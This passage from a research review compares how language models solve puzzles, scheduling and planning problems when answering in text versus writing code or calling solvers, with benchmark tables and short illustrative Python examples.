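A model that programs better has less trouble with such tasks. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 56% on BoxLift when it answered in text, 86% with code and 92% when it reasoned before writing code. It scored higher with the code prompt than with the text prompt on four of the five tasks it attempted.

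Chen and colleagues also argue that code restricts how a model can reason. In one question, Jane quit her job on March 20, 2020, 176 days have passed since then, and the model must give the date one year before today. GPT-4o answered correctly in text, but the program it wrote left out the 176 days. On date questions overall, GPT-4o scored 88% in text and 64% with code.

Adding the 176 days takes one line of Python, so the program was not hard to write. But the example doesn't show that the format caused the omission. Letting GPT-4o reason in words before coding should have removed much of the restriction, but it raised the score only to 72%. In a later experiment by Tong and colleagues, models did equally well in English and in code that they simulated themselves, which also counts against a large general effect of format.

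There is much better evidence for another cause, which is that some programs don't search. For the numbers 2, 4, 7 and 8, a program that searches could look like this:

```python
from itertools import permutations, product

def solve(numbers):
    for a, b, c, d in permutations(numbers):
        for p, q, r in product("+-*/", repeat=3):
            for e in (f"(({a}{p}{b}){q}{c}){r}{d}",
                      f"({a}{p}({b}{q}{c})){r}{d}",
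                      f"({a}{p}{b}){q}({c}{r}{d})",
                      f"{a}{p}(({b}{q}{c}){r}{d})",
                      f"{a}{p}({b}{q}({c}{r}{d}))"):
                try:
                    if abs(eval(e) - 24) < 1e-6:
                        return e
                except ZeroDivisionError:
                    pass

print(solve([2, 4, 7, 8]))
```

There are 24 orders of the numbers, 64 choices of operations and five ways to place the brackets, which makes 7,680 expressions. One of them is ((8/2)*7)-4, so the program will find a solution.

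A model can also write a program like this one:

```python
guesses = ["(8-2)*4+7", "(7-4)*8+2", "8*4-7-2"]
for g in guesses:
    if eval(g) == 24:
        print(g)
```

The three expressions equal 31, 26 and 23, so the program prints nothing. It is a direct answer in the form of a program, because the model had to come up with the expressions itself and Python only did the arithmetic.

Small changes to the prompt determined which kind of program a model wrote. These are the percentages of Game of 24 puzzles solved:

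| Prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Use code to answer the following question" | 5 | 9 | 12 |
| AutoGen's instructions next to the question | 88 | 13 | 91 |
| Code Interpreter, question alone | 18 | 62 | 92 |
| Code Interpreter, told to use code | 63 | 83 | 6 |

GPT-3.5 wrote code for every puzzle in all four conditions, but its score ranged from 6% to 92%. Explicitly asking for code made it write worse programs. No wording worked for every model. For example, GPT-4o scored 88% with AutoGen's instructions, while Claude 3 Sonnet scored 5%.

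The low scores in the "Code" column for the Game of 24 are therefore due more to a vague request than to a weakness of programs. Katz and colleagues instead asked GPT-4 for a successor function and a goal test, a request that is hard to answer with a list of guesses, and got a perfect score on the same puzzle.

### When the model decides

With Code Interpreter and no further instructions, GPT-4o decided whether to run code. It multiplied small numbers correctly in text and used code for very large ones. For numbers in between, it often answered in text and got the answer wrong. It used code for 77% of the multiplications and got all of these right, but about 70% of its text answers were wrong. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 always used code and made no mistakes.

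The same thing happened in the Game of 24, where GPT-4o answered every puzzle in text and did much worse than the two smaller models. Chen and colleagues call this *inverse scaling*, meaning that a more capable model gets worse results. They attribute it to overconfidence, but the models' choices between code and text can't establish that alone, since OpenAI may, for example, have trained GPT-4o to avoid unnecessary tool calls.

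One method was to ask each model to rate its confidence in code and in text from 0 to 10, then use whichever scored higher. GPT-4o improved to 91% on multiplication and 66% on the Game of 24. But o1-preview and Mixtral 8x7B, a smaller open model, did considerably worse than when given only the question.

A more reliable method was to have the model answer once in text and once in code, then give both answers and the program's output to the same model for a final decision. Chen and colleagues divided each method's score by the best score on that task and averaged the results. The combined method scored 79.5 across the six models, compared with 77.2 for code alone and 73.9 for text alone.

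The combined method gained 2.3 points but used more than five times as many tokens as code alone, an average of 3,680 per question compared with 683. It did worse than code alone with o1-preview, whose programs were usually better than its text answers, and with GPT-3.5, which was bad at picking the better answer.

Showing the model its code's output and letting it revise once took only 1,275 tokens. This helped GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with the prompts that mostly produced code. Revising text answers made them worse, probably because the model had no new information. GPT-3.5 did worse after revising, whichever prompt was used.

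### CodeSteer

*CodeSteer* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2025) uses a second model, a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, to choose between code and text. This guide model prompts GPT-4o to solve the task with one or the other, then either accepts the answer or gives new guidance, for up to five turns. It can recommend a method such as A* or depth-first search, or switch GPT-4o to text after several programs have failed.

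Two checkers help the guide judge answers. The *symbolic checker* is a fixed script that looks for loops, searches, permutations and similar features in GPT-4o's code. If it finds too few, it adds a warning that the program may be too simple. This is meant to catch programs that only test guesses. The *self-answer checker* has GPT-4o write and run a program that checks its answer against the rules in the question. If GPT-4o has misread a rule, the same mistake can appear in both the answer and the check.

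To produce training data, the researchers had GPT-4o play both roles, with extra hints, and kept about 12,000 conversations that ended in a correct answer. A guide trained to imitate these conversations doesn't learn that starting with code is better if some of them start with code and others try text first and then switch to code. The researchers therefore gave the last two turns double weight. They then used direct preference optimization to train the guide on about 5,500 pairs of better and worse advice.

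Advice was ranked by a score. A conversation that ends at turn i scores 15 − i if the answer is correct and −i if it is wrong. Earlier advice gets the average score of the continuations sampled after it. For example, if "use code" leads to two correct answers at turn 2, it scores 13. If "use text" leads to one correct and one wrong answer at turn 2, it scores 5.5, the average of 13 and −2. The guide therefore learns to prefer code for this question.

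The researchers kept a pair only if its scores differed by more than 2 and at least one was positive. If both scores could be negative, a wrong answer at turn 2 would count as better than a wrong answer at turn 5, and the guide might learn to give up early.

CodeSteer was tested on *SymBench*, a set of 37 task types with adjustable difficulty. These were chosen from 45 existing types because GPT-4o still did poorly on them. The guide was trained on 28 of the 37, and the other nine appeared only in the test.

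| Method | All 37 types | The nine new types |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, question alone | 53.3 | 34.5 |
| GPT-4o with Code Interpreter | 70.5 | 61.9 |
| GPT-4o, with a trained model choosing code or text once | 77.9 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4o with CodeSteer | 86.4 | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 76.8 | 69.1 |
| o1 | 82.7 | 79.4 |

These scores are again relative to the best result on each task. The guided GPT-4o scored higher than o1 overall, but o1 did better on 20 of the 37 task types and worse on 15. In BlocksWorld, o1 solved every problem and the guided GPT-4o solved 52%.

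CodeSteer's plain average is 75.2%, compared with 72.3% for o1. Nearly all of the difference comes from Sudoku, where CodeSteer solved every puzzle and o1 solved none. GPT-4o with Code Interpreter also solved every Sudoku, so the guide wasn't necessary there.

Having a similarly trained small model choose between code and text just once gave about three quarters of CodeSteer's gain over GPT-4o alone. This used 587 GPT-4o tokens per question, compared with 4,693 for CodeSteer. The checkers account for much of the remaining gain, since CodeSteer's score fell to 77.3 without the symbolic checker and to 75.0 without the self-answer checker.

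The guide also helped o1, whose average on five of the new types rose from 62% to 86%. Since o1 otherwise answered in text, running code at all may explain part of this gain. CodeSteer didn't fully solve the problem it was built for, because on medium-difficulty problems the guide still sometimes chose text and got a wrong answer.

In *R1-Code-Interpreter*, Chen and Liu (2025) trained the solving model to choose between code and text without a guide. They collected 144 kinds of reasoning and planning tasks and set aside 37 for testing. On those 37, training raised their 14-billion-parameter model's score from 44.1% to 72.4%, slightly above the 70.9% scored by GPT-4o with Code Interpreter.

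### What current models choose

The old pattern only partly holds for the strongest models tested in 2026. They still answer many easy problems in text, but they run much more code on hard problems, where code helps them.

Pati, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MathConstraint*, gave 12 models an easy and a hard set of combinatorial problems, such as coloring a graph or placing queens on a chessboard. The models had to find a solution or report that none exists. In one condition they could choose to run Python, with SAT and SMT solvers available, for up to eight rounds. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and with these tools, and how often the models ran code per problem when they had the choice:

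| Model | Easy, without → with tools | Runs per easy problem | Hard, without → with tools | Runs per hard problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.6 → 91.7 | 0.4 | 66.9 → 80.9 | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3 → 90.2 | 1.1 | 42.6 → 77.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.2 → 91.4 | 1.7 | 51.7 → 72.9 | 3.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.2 → 89.8 | 2.8 | 18.5 → 70.5 | 4.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82.7 → 71.8 | 2.0 | 39.5 → 41.3 | 4.0 |

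GPT-5.5 ran code only 111 times on the 266 easy problems, so it answered more than half of them without code, yet it had the highest score. Sonnet, which ran without extended thinking, used code far more and gained the most from it. These averages don't show whether the remaining mistakes came from problems where a model wrongly skipped code, as GPT-4o did with multiplication.

The gains on the hard set may also be overstated, because Pati and colleagues limited answer length. Of Opus's 189 failures without tools, 128 hit this limit.

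DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 11 points lower on the easy problems with tools than without. Bad programs may not be the main reason, because on the hard set it failed to submit its answer through the required function for 156 of 329 problems, and only 32 of those answers were correct.

In 2026, models more often wrote programs that carried out the search. Between 26% and 61% of the code runs on the hard problems used plain loops without a solver, and many of the others called a SAT or SMT solver. But the count of plain loops doesn't separate full searches from loops over a few guesses, so it can't show that models have stopped writing the latter.

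Comparing the same tasks with and without code gives a better picture of the choice to use code. *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on tasks that change simulated databases, such as adding certain songs to a playlist or booking meeting rooms. Access to code raised every model's score, and the average rose from about 55% to 64%.

A model's score was almost the same with or without access to code on tasks where it never used code, which were mostly easy. Access to code made a large difference on tasks where the model always used it. This suggests that the models generally skipped code where they didn't need it. However, the tasks are not puzzles, and the code mainly collected and filtered data.

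Smaller open models tend to make the opposite mistake, calling tools too often. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen3 and Llama models tools for arithmetic, looking up facts and tracing procedures. On 750 easy tasks, Qwen3-1.7B made 864 tool calls and Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482. Telling the models that tools were expensive reduced calls, but often on hard tasks too. For one Qwen3 model, making one fewer call per task lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones.

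Sun and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activations, taken before it wrote anything, to predict whether it would need a tool. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. They used its prediction to choose the opening sentence of the reply, such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool". This cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%. The activations therefore contained usable information about when a model needed a tool, which the models' own choices didn't reflect well.

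A model can run code without relying on it to find the answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a case in which the reasoning model Qwen3-235B-Thinking worked out an answer in text and used Python only to confirm it. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), by contrast, a model trained to use code used it more often to explore small cases and enumerate possibilities than to do arithmetic.

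A model can also reject a correct result from its code. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) tested four models on four sets of math problems. For every model on every set, at least 15% of the errors occurred because the code gave the right answer and the model kept its own wrong one. Someone who wants the program's solution should therefore take it from the program's output rather than the model's closing message.

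## Calendars, trips and other everyday constraint problems

Finding an hour when two colleagues are both free takes very little searching. A model has more trouble working out the rules, which are written in ordinary sentences and sometimes left unstated. A solver can help only with the search, so everyday problems are a demanding test of how well a model can translate a description into a formal problem.

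Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025), in *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, compared programs with direct answers on four problem types. Three come from a benchmark called NaturalPlan:

- In calendar scheduling, the model finds a meeting time that suits everyone.
- In trip planning, it arranges stays of given lengths in several cities, using only direct flights.
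- In meeting planning, it arranges to see friends in different parts of a city, allowing for their hours and the travel times.

The fourth type, from the benchmark ZebraLogic, consists of logic grid puzzles, in which clues determine who has which attributes.

### Three outputs from six models

Amonkar and colleagues tested six models on 100 instances of each type. GPT-5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B are reasoning models, while DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B are not. Each model wrote a direct answer, a Python program with its own search, and a program that states the constraints for the Z3 solver. The programs were scored both as first written and after a refinement loop, but direct answers got no second attempt. In the loop, a program that crashed or found no plan went back to the model with a message saying so, up to five times.

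Even so, programs did worse than direct answers in 12 of the 16 combinations of a reasoning model and a problem type, and in four of the eight combinations with the other models. (The abstract gives the total as 15, not 16.) The contrast was sharpest for Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, which consistently did better with direct answers on trip planning and with programs on meeting planning. The constraints listed for meeting planning leave out the goal of seeing as many friends as possible, so some valid plans that included fewer friends than possible may have counted as correct.

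Python beat Z3 in 15 of the 24 combinations, although Z3 does the searching itself. Models have seen far more ordinary Python than Z3 code in training. Writing programs also took less reasoning than answering directly in almost every case.

A count of wins doesn't show how large the gaps were. The paper's conclusion has also shifted between versions. In 2025, under the title *Are LLMs Better Formalizers than Solvers on Complex Problems?*, it reported that the advantage others had found for formalizing does not hold on real-life problems. One version from 2026 calls the two approaches comparable in accuracy and describes programs as more stable when constraints are added. Another stresses that programs lose more often than they win and also get much worse on complex problems. In 10 of 12 combinations outside calendar scheduling, Python programs solved less than half as many problems in the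 most constrained fifth as in the least constrained fifth, even after revision.

The two methods were about equally accurate, but neither was reliable on heavily constrained problems. Results from BlocksWorld, a classical planning puzzle, don't carry over to these problems. *Language Model Planners do not Scale, but do Formalizers?* (2026) found that formalizing handles far larger BlocksWorld instances than direct answers do.

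An unstated rule may help explain the result on trip planning. One problem requires four days in Madrid, three in Dublin and two in Tallinn, within seven days. These add up to nine, so the trip is possible only if a day of flying counts in both cities, with Madrid on days 1 to 4, Dublin on days 4 to 6 and Tallinn on days 6 and 7. The prompt only hints at this rule, through its sample output. A model that works through the plan in text can notice the mismatch and adjust, while one that writes a program has to get the rule right before it has seen any plan.

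### A misread calendar

The refinement loop fixed most crashes and most cases where a program found no plan, so the remaining failures were mainly programs that ran but returned a wrong plan. Amonkar and colleagues examined 80 programs by Qwen3 and GPT-5 that had found no plan or a wrong one. Most errors were constraints the model had included but written incorrectly. These made up 95% of Qwen3's errors, while missing constraints and misuse of the solver were rare.

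One of the calendar problems shows why such errors get through. James and John need an hour together on Monday between 9:00 and 17:00. Both are busy from 11:30 to 12:00. James also has an appointment from 14:30 to 15:00, and John has three more: one from 9:30 to 11:00, one from 12:30 to 13:30 and one from 14:30 to 16:30. The only free hour is 13:30 to 14:30. Suppose a model writes this program, with the times as decimals:

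```python
james = [(11.5, 12), (14.5, 15)]
john = [(9.5, 11), (11.5, 12), (12.5, 13), (14.5, 16.5)]

starts = [9 + i / 2 for i in range(15)]
free = [s for s in starts
        if all(s + 1 <= a or s >= b for a, b in james + john)]
print(free[0] if free else "No plan found")
```

The program ends John's 12:30 appointment at 13:00 instead of 13:30, so it prints 13.0, half an hour before John is free. The refinement loop doesn't correct the error because the program ran without crashing and found a plan.

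If the model had made the opposite mistake and ended the appointment at 14:00, no hour would be free. The program would print "No plan found", and the model would get a chance to correct the mistake. A misreading that makes a problem too strict can therefore show up in the program's output. Catching one that makes the problem too loose usually requires checking the plan against the original calendar.

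### Answers written into the program

A model can also write a program that doesn't search. One trip had to fit seven days in Bucharest, seven in Lyon and four in Porto into 16 days. In its program's comments, o3-mini worked out that the flights fall on days 7 and 13. The code only prints the finished itinerary, so it amounts to a direct answer written in Python, and running it doesn't check whether the itinerary is correct.

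In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B write 2,000 programs for calendar, meeting, logic grid and BlocksWorld problems. The prompts told the models to let the program solve the problem. In 85% of cases, the model started solving it anyway in its written reasoning, and usually reached a complete answer.

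Most programs then repeated the search from scratch. Only 163 of the 1,791 programs that ran reused any decisions from the reasoning. Of these, 47 just printed the answer, and 40 of the 47 came from GPT-OSS writing Python for meeting planning.

These hard-coded programs are exactly as reliable as the reasoning behind them. When the reasoning had reached a wrong answer, none of the 19 hard-coded programs was correct, compared with 32% of the 84 programs that searched independently. When it had reached the right answer, all 26 hard-coded programs passed, so testing the output can't distinguish them from programs that search. Of the 84 programs that searched after a wrong answer, 37 still printed that same answer, as would happen if the model misread a rule and used the misreading in both places.

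Warning the models against solving the problem themselves reduced the share of reasoning they spent solving it by only about a quarter. In another version, the prompt contained only placeholders such as Person1 and T1, and the program received the real names and times when it ran. This removed 97% of the solving and made hard-coding impossible. Accuracy rose by 2.6 percentage points, which is within the margin of error.

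Amonkar and colleagues' follow-up study tested placeholders with two models, and only on calendar and meeting problems. Placeholders also require someone to take the values out of the text beforehand, so the model no longer does part of the reading, including the step where it could turn 13:30 into 13:00.

### Wishes as well as rules

Everyday requests often include preferences, such as finishing a certain job early if possible. Maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT) extends the SAT problem to handle them. The solver must satisfy every *hard* clause while keeping the total weight of the *soft* clauses it breaks as low as possible. Orvalho, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability*, had models write Python code that builds a MaxSAT formula and calls a solver.

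In one example, six jobs share a machine with time slots 0 to 7. J5 must run before J0 and J4, and both J2 and J3 must run before J1. Each job has a preferred deadline and a penalty for missing it. One encoding has a variable for each job and slot that is true if the job starts in that slot. Hard clauses give each job exactly one start, keep two jobs out of the same slot and enforce the order. The soft clause for J0, whose deadline is slot 4, is satisfied if J0 starts in any slot from 0 to 4.

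GPT-5.5 put J1 in slot 2 and J2 in slot 5 when it answered in text, which breaks a hard rule. Its MaxSAT program scheduled J3, J5, J4, J0, J2 and J1, in that order, in slots 1 to 6. This schedule misses only J1's deadline of slot 0, which no valid schedule can meet.

This schedule has the lowest possible penalty, and Orvalho and colleagues call it optimal, but the program did not follow the task's instruction to choose the earliest schedule in a tie. Slot 0 is empty, and every job could start one slot sooner without raising the penalty.

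The refinement loop returned error messages about running the code, using the solver or formatting the output, for at most five rounds. A reference encoding, which the models never saw, determined whether the final solution was both feasible and optimal. The table gives the percentage that passed, out of 100 instances in each family:

| Problem family | Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Python | MaxSAT | MaxSAT, plan first |
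|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent set | GPT-5.5 | 0 | 2 | 13 | 32 | 51 |
| Independent set | Qwen3-Coder | 0 | 0 | 6 | 15 | 20 |
| Scheduling | GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 41 | 56 |
| Scheduling | Qwen3-Coder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 4 |
| Set cover | GPT-5.5 | 29 | 33 | 45 | 76 | 82 |
| Set cover | Qwen3-Coder | 17 | 27 | 25 | 49 | 29 |

The independent set problem is to pick as many points in a network as possible with no two connected. The set cover problem is to choose sets that together contain every required element. With MaxSAT, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5 in all three families.

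MaxSAT's lead is large, but the zeros for text are surprising, since GPT-5.5 solved 66.9% of MathConstraint's hard combinatorial problems without tools. The task here is harder because a valid but suboptimal answer counts as a failure. The zeros may also partly reflect how Orvalho and colleagues ran the models.

Preferences caused most of the remaining failures with MaxSAT. When GPT-5.5 wrote code without planning first, it solved every independent-set instance that had no preferences, but only 4%, 12% and 12% of instances with the three kinds of preference. The solver is exact, so these failures must come from the code the model wrote.

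Having the model first list the variables, constraints and preferences helped GPT-5.5 and Gemini in every problem family. It made Qwen3-Coder and Llama 3.3 worse at scheduling and set cover. The two stronger models may be better at turning such a list into working code.

### The same problem in everyday words

Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller (2025), in *A Knapsack by Any Other Name*, tested the effect of wording by presenting the same instances in different ways. In the textbook version of graph coloring, the task is to use the fewest colors such that no two connected points share one. In an everyday version, a teacher divides students into as few groups as possible without putting friends together. If student 1 is friends with 3 and 4, and student 2 with 4, the teacher needs only two groups, one with students 1 and 2 and the other with 3 and 4.

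A third version keeps the textbook wording but inverts the rule, so that no two *unconnected* points may share a color. It also swaps the connected and unconnected pairs, so the same coloring remains correct.

GPT-4o answered in text, after seeing one worked example, or wrote Python that called Gurobi, a solver for integer linear programs. These are the percentages of instances it solved optimally, with the everyday scores averaged over three settings:

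| Problem | Method | Textbook | Everyday | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph coloring | Text | 60 | 55 | 1 |
| Graph coloring | Code and solver | 56 | 12 | 15 |
| Knapsack | Text | 50 | 48 | 45 |
| Knapsack | Code and solver | 89 | 82 | 89 |
| Traveling salesman | Text | 37 | 28 | 28 |
| Traveling salesman | Code and solver | 86 | 49 | 75 |

On the traveling salesman problem, everyday wording hurt the performance of code far more than that of text answers. On graph coloring, it widened text's lead over code from 4 points to 43. Someone who tested GPT-4o only on textbook problems would have overestimated how much a solver helps a teacher or an event planner.

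The text scores are also unimpressive, because a simple rule that colors the best-connected points first found the optimum for 98% of the coloring instances. When Duchnowski and colleagues selected instances that such rules don't solve, GPT-4o's scores on the textbook versions fell to between 15% and 25% when it answered in text, but stayed between 60% and 92% when it wrote code.

Models struggled with the inverted rule even when they noticed it. Only 16% of GPT-4o's wrong solutions from code would have been correct under the ordinary rule, so few of these failures came from overlooking the word that inverted the rule.

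DeepSeek-R1 handled everyday wording much better. With code, its score rose from 91% to 97% on graph coloring and fell from 82% to 76% on the traveling salesman problem. Its traveling salesman score in text fell from 35% to 23%. The researchers read 100 of R1's failed text answers across all problems and found that in 93 of them it had run out of tokens before settling on a solution. A higher token limit would probably have raised its text scores.

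Someone else can also formulate the problem, so that the model translates only the data. Wang and Roth, in *LLMs as Translators, Not Thinkers*, used GPT-4o and o1 this way on four NP-hard problems. One is to find a delivery route that visits every hub once and returns to the start. The model turns the description into a list of connections, and an existing program searches for the route. The descriptions also contain irrelevant details, such as how many packages a hub processes per day.

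Translation was more accurate than both answering in text and a tree search in which the model suggested changes to a solution, and it was cheaper than the tree search. The format mattered a great deal. Listing each hub's neighbors in the order the text mentions them worked better than listing them alphabetically or as separate pairs, perhaps because it requires the least rearranging. Translation works only if the user already knows which problem it is and has a program for it.

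### Improving a plan in text

The best results for text come from Mind Evolution, a method that Lee, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking*, built around a program that evaluates plans. It works in rounds:

1. The model writes several complete plans.
2. The evaluator scores each plan and lists the constraints it breaks.
3. The model analyzes the faults in the role of a critic, then writes a better plan in the role of an author. It can combine up to five earlier plans, and those with higher scores are more likely to be chosen.
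4. The new plans join the old ones for the next round.

Four groups of plans develop separately and exchange their best members. The search stops after ten rounds, or 800 plans, if it hasn't found a valid one earlier. Lee and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on two NaturalPlan types and on TravelPlanner, where each trip has a budget and preferences about food and rooms. The table gives the percentage of problems solved:

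| Method | TravelPlanner | Trip planning | Meeting planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 5.6 | 20.6 | 20.8 |
| Up to 800 independent answers | 55.6 | 77.2 | 69.4 |
| Repeated revision of ten answers | 82.8 | 74.4 | 62.0 |
| Mind Evolution | 95.6 | 96.2 | 85.0 |
| Mind Evolution, then Gemini 1.5 Pro on unsolved problems | 100 | 100 | 98.4 |

With Flash alone, this cost between 17 and 52 cents per problem at 2024 prices. Even without any revision, using the evaluator to pick a valid plan from up to 800 independent ones raised the score on TravelPlanner tenfold.

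The evaluator supplies the constraints in a form that code can check, a score for each plan, and a message naming each violation, all of which a model answering on its own lacks. For trip planning, a script extracts the constraints from the question. For meeting planning, the benchmark provides them as structured data. For TravelPlanner's test problems, Gemini extracted them from the text by majority vote over several attempts.

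TravelPlanner also has rules that aren't stated in the question, such as returning to the starting city and not visiting the same restaurant twice. The model gets these rules from the evaluator's messages. A version that used the scores and the critic had a success rate of 76.1%, and adding the messages raised it to 91.1%.

Lee and colleagues present the method as a way to avoid formalizing, since checking a plan is often easier than describing the whole problem to a solver. The model writes no formal description, but a person has still put the rules into code, so a conventional search may also be possible. Lee and colleagues left out calendar scheduling because a program can solve it by trying every possible meeting time. They also report that an earlier system, in which GPT-4 formalized TravelPlanner problems for a solver, solved 98.9% of the same validation problems.

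These results also don't show that answering in text beats writing programs on NaturalPlan, because the programs in Amonkar and colleagues' comparison had no evaluator to identify broken constraints. An evaluator would have returned the program that booked John at 13:00 to the model and pointed out the conflict. A fair comparison would give both methods the same evaluator and the same number of attempts.

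Asking for answers in text has a clearer advantage when code can check a solution but can't easily write one. In StegPoet, a task that Lee and colleagues designed, the model hides a series of numbers in a poem, story or essay. It assigns a word to each number, then uses those words in the right order with enough other words between them. A solver could easily order the assigned words, but something else would have to write the text around them. Flash solved one of 101 problems with up to 800 independent answers. Mind Evolution solved 47 with Flash, and 88 in total after Pro worked on the rest.

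## What happens as the puzzle grows

In theory, a program's advantage over a written solution grows with the size of the instance. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on the effect of size. The experiment tested reasoning models on four puzzles, making each puzzle larger while keeping its rules fixed.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves | Accuracy collapsed at about |
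|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^n − 1 | 8 or 9 disks |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one gap, never moving backwards | (n + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each color |
| River Crossing | Row n actors and their n agents across a river; no actor may be with another's agent unless their own is there too | 11 for three pairs | 3 pairs |
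| BlocksWorld | Rearrange n blocks on three stacks | Roughly proportional to n | 30 blocks |

The models included DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each had 25 attempts at every puzzle size, mostly with a limit of 64,000 tokens, and a simulator checked every move. On the smallest puzzles, models without long reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones, and both kinds scored close to zero on the largest. As the puzzles neared the size at which their accuracy fell to almost zero, the reasoning models began to write shorter reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left.

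Accuracy on Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes even when the prompt included the algorithm. The Tower of Hanoi result is striking because the supplied pseudocode determines every move. The Checker Jumping result is much weaker evidence because its pseudocode is a backtracking search that tries every possible move, so the model still had to work through the dead ends to find the solution.

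### Tower of Hanoi as a list and as a program

Before the largest of n disks can move, the other n − 1 have to be on the spare peg. Afterwards they have to move again, on top of the largest disk. The fewest moves for n disks is therefore twice the number for n − 1 disks plus one, which gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and in general 2^n − 1. The same reasoning gives a program:

```python
def hanoi(n, source, target, spare):
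    if n > 0:
        yield from hanoi(n - 1, source, spare, target)
        yield n, source, target
        yield from hanoi(n - 1, spare, target, source)
```

These five lines produce seven moves for three disks and 32,767 for fifteen. The table shows how the written list grows, using the estimate of ten tokens per move from *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). The last column gives the error rate per move at which a model has a 50% chance of writing the whole list without a mistake, if its errors are independent.

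| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Error rate for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.07% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 0.02% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 0.002% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 10.5 million | 0.00007% |

Each added disk doubles the list of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success. A model with a constant error rate per move that solves 90% of puzzles with six disks would solve 81% with seven, 66% with eight, 43% with nine, 19% with ten and 3% with eleven. A constant error rate therefore looks like a sudden collapse when success is plotted against the number of disks.

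*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. It reports a test in which models had to give only the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disks numbered at random so that the models couldn't recite a memorized solution. As c grew, accuracy fell along the curve that small random errors would produce.

But a constant error rate doesn't explain all of the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. When Shojaee and colleagues removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's output by having it always choose the most likely next token, its accuracy still collapsed.

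More recent models show the same pattern. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, DeepSeek V3.2 and three other models on nine puzzles, including Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping and River Crossing. Accuracy was high on small puzzles and dropped sharply, often by more than half, beyond a size that depended on the puzzle. They interpret the sharp drop as a sign of pattern matching, because they expect algorithmic reasoning to get worse gradually. But their own formula for Tower of Hanoi, p^(2^n − 1), also gives a sharp drop for a model that follows the right algorithm and makes rare mistakes, so the drop is not enough to tell pattern matching from algorithmic reasoning.

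### Output limits and impossible crossings

Lawsen argued that the collapse came mostly from the design of the experiment. At ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens can hold the full list of moves for 12 disks but not 13, and the original tests included larger puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks.

The token limit can't explain failures with eight disks, whose solution takes about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen suggests that models choose to cut their lists short, and cites one that ended its list "to avoid making this too long". Shortening a list wouldn't explain illegal moves, though, and the first one usually came early, around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks.

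*BeyondBench* (2025) describes one such failure. At move 23 of a seven-disk puzzle, the small model Qwen3-4B generated an illegal move that put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3. It continued to move 63, where its output stated that all the disks had arrived. Seven disks need at least 127 moves, and 63 is the minimum for six.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the role of the output limit by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the current position. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of it took turns, they struggled from four disks on, often moving back and forth without making progress.

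Lawsen's objection to the river puzzle is stronger. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs, yet the original experiment counted failures on these instances against the models. Shojaee and colleagues later removed those instances, and point out that accuracy had already mostly collapsed at three pairs, where a solution exists.

Not every model collapsed that early. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable crossings, Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs, and it reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four. Its hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three. In a boat for four, one pair can stay aboard and ferry the others one pair at a time, which takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs but needs no search. A boat for three has no room for this. The number of moves is therefore a poor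 measure of difficulty when one puzzle has an obvious pattern and another doesn't.

Lawsen also asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a Lua function that prints the solution for 15 disks. The models did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a reliable figure. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) likewise attributes the collapse to a test that confined models to text and barred them from using tools.

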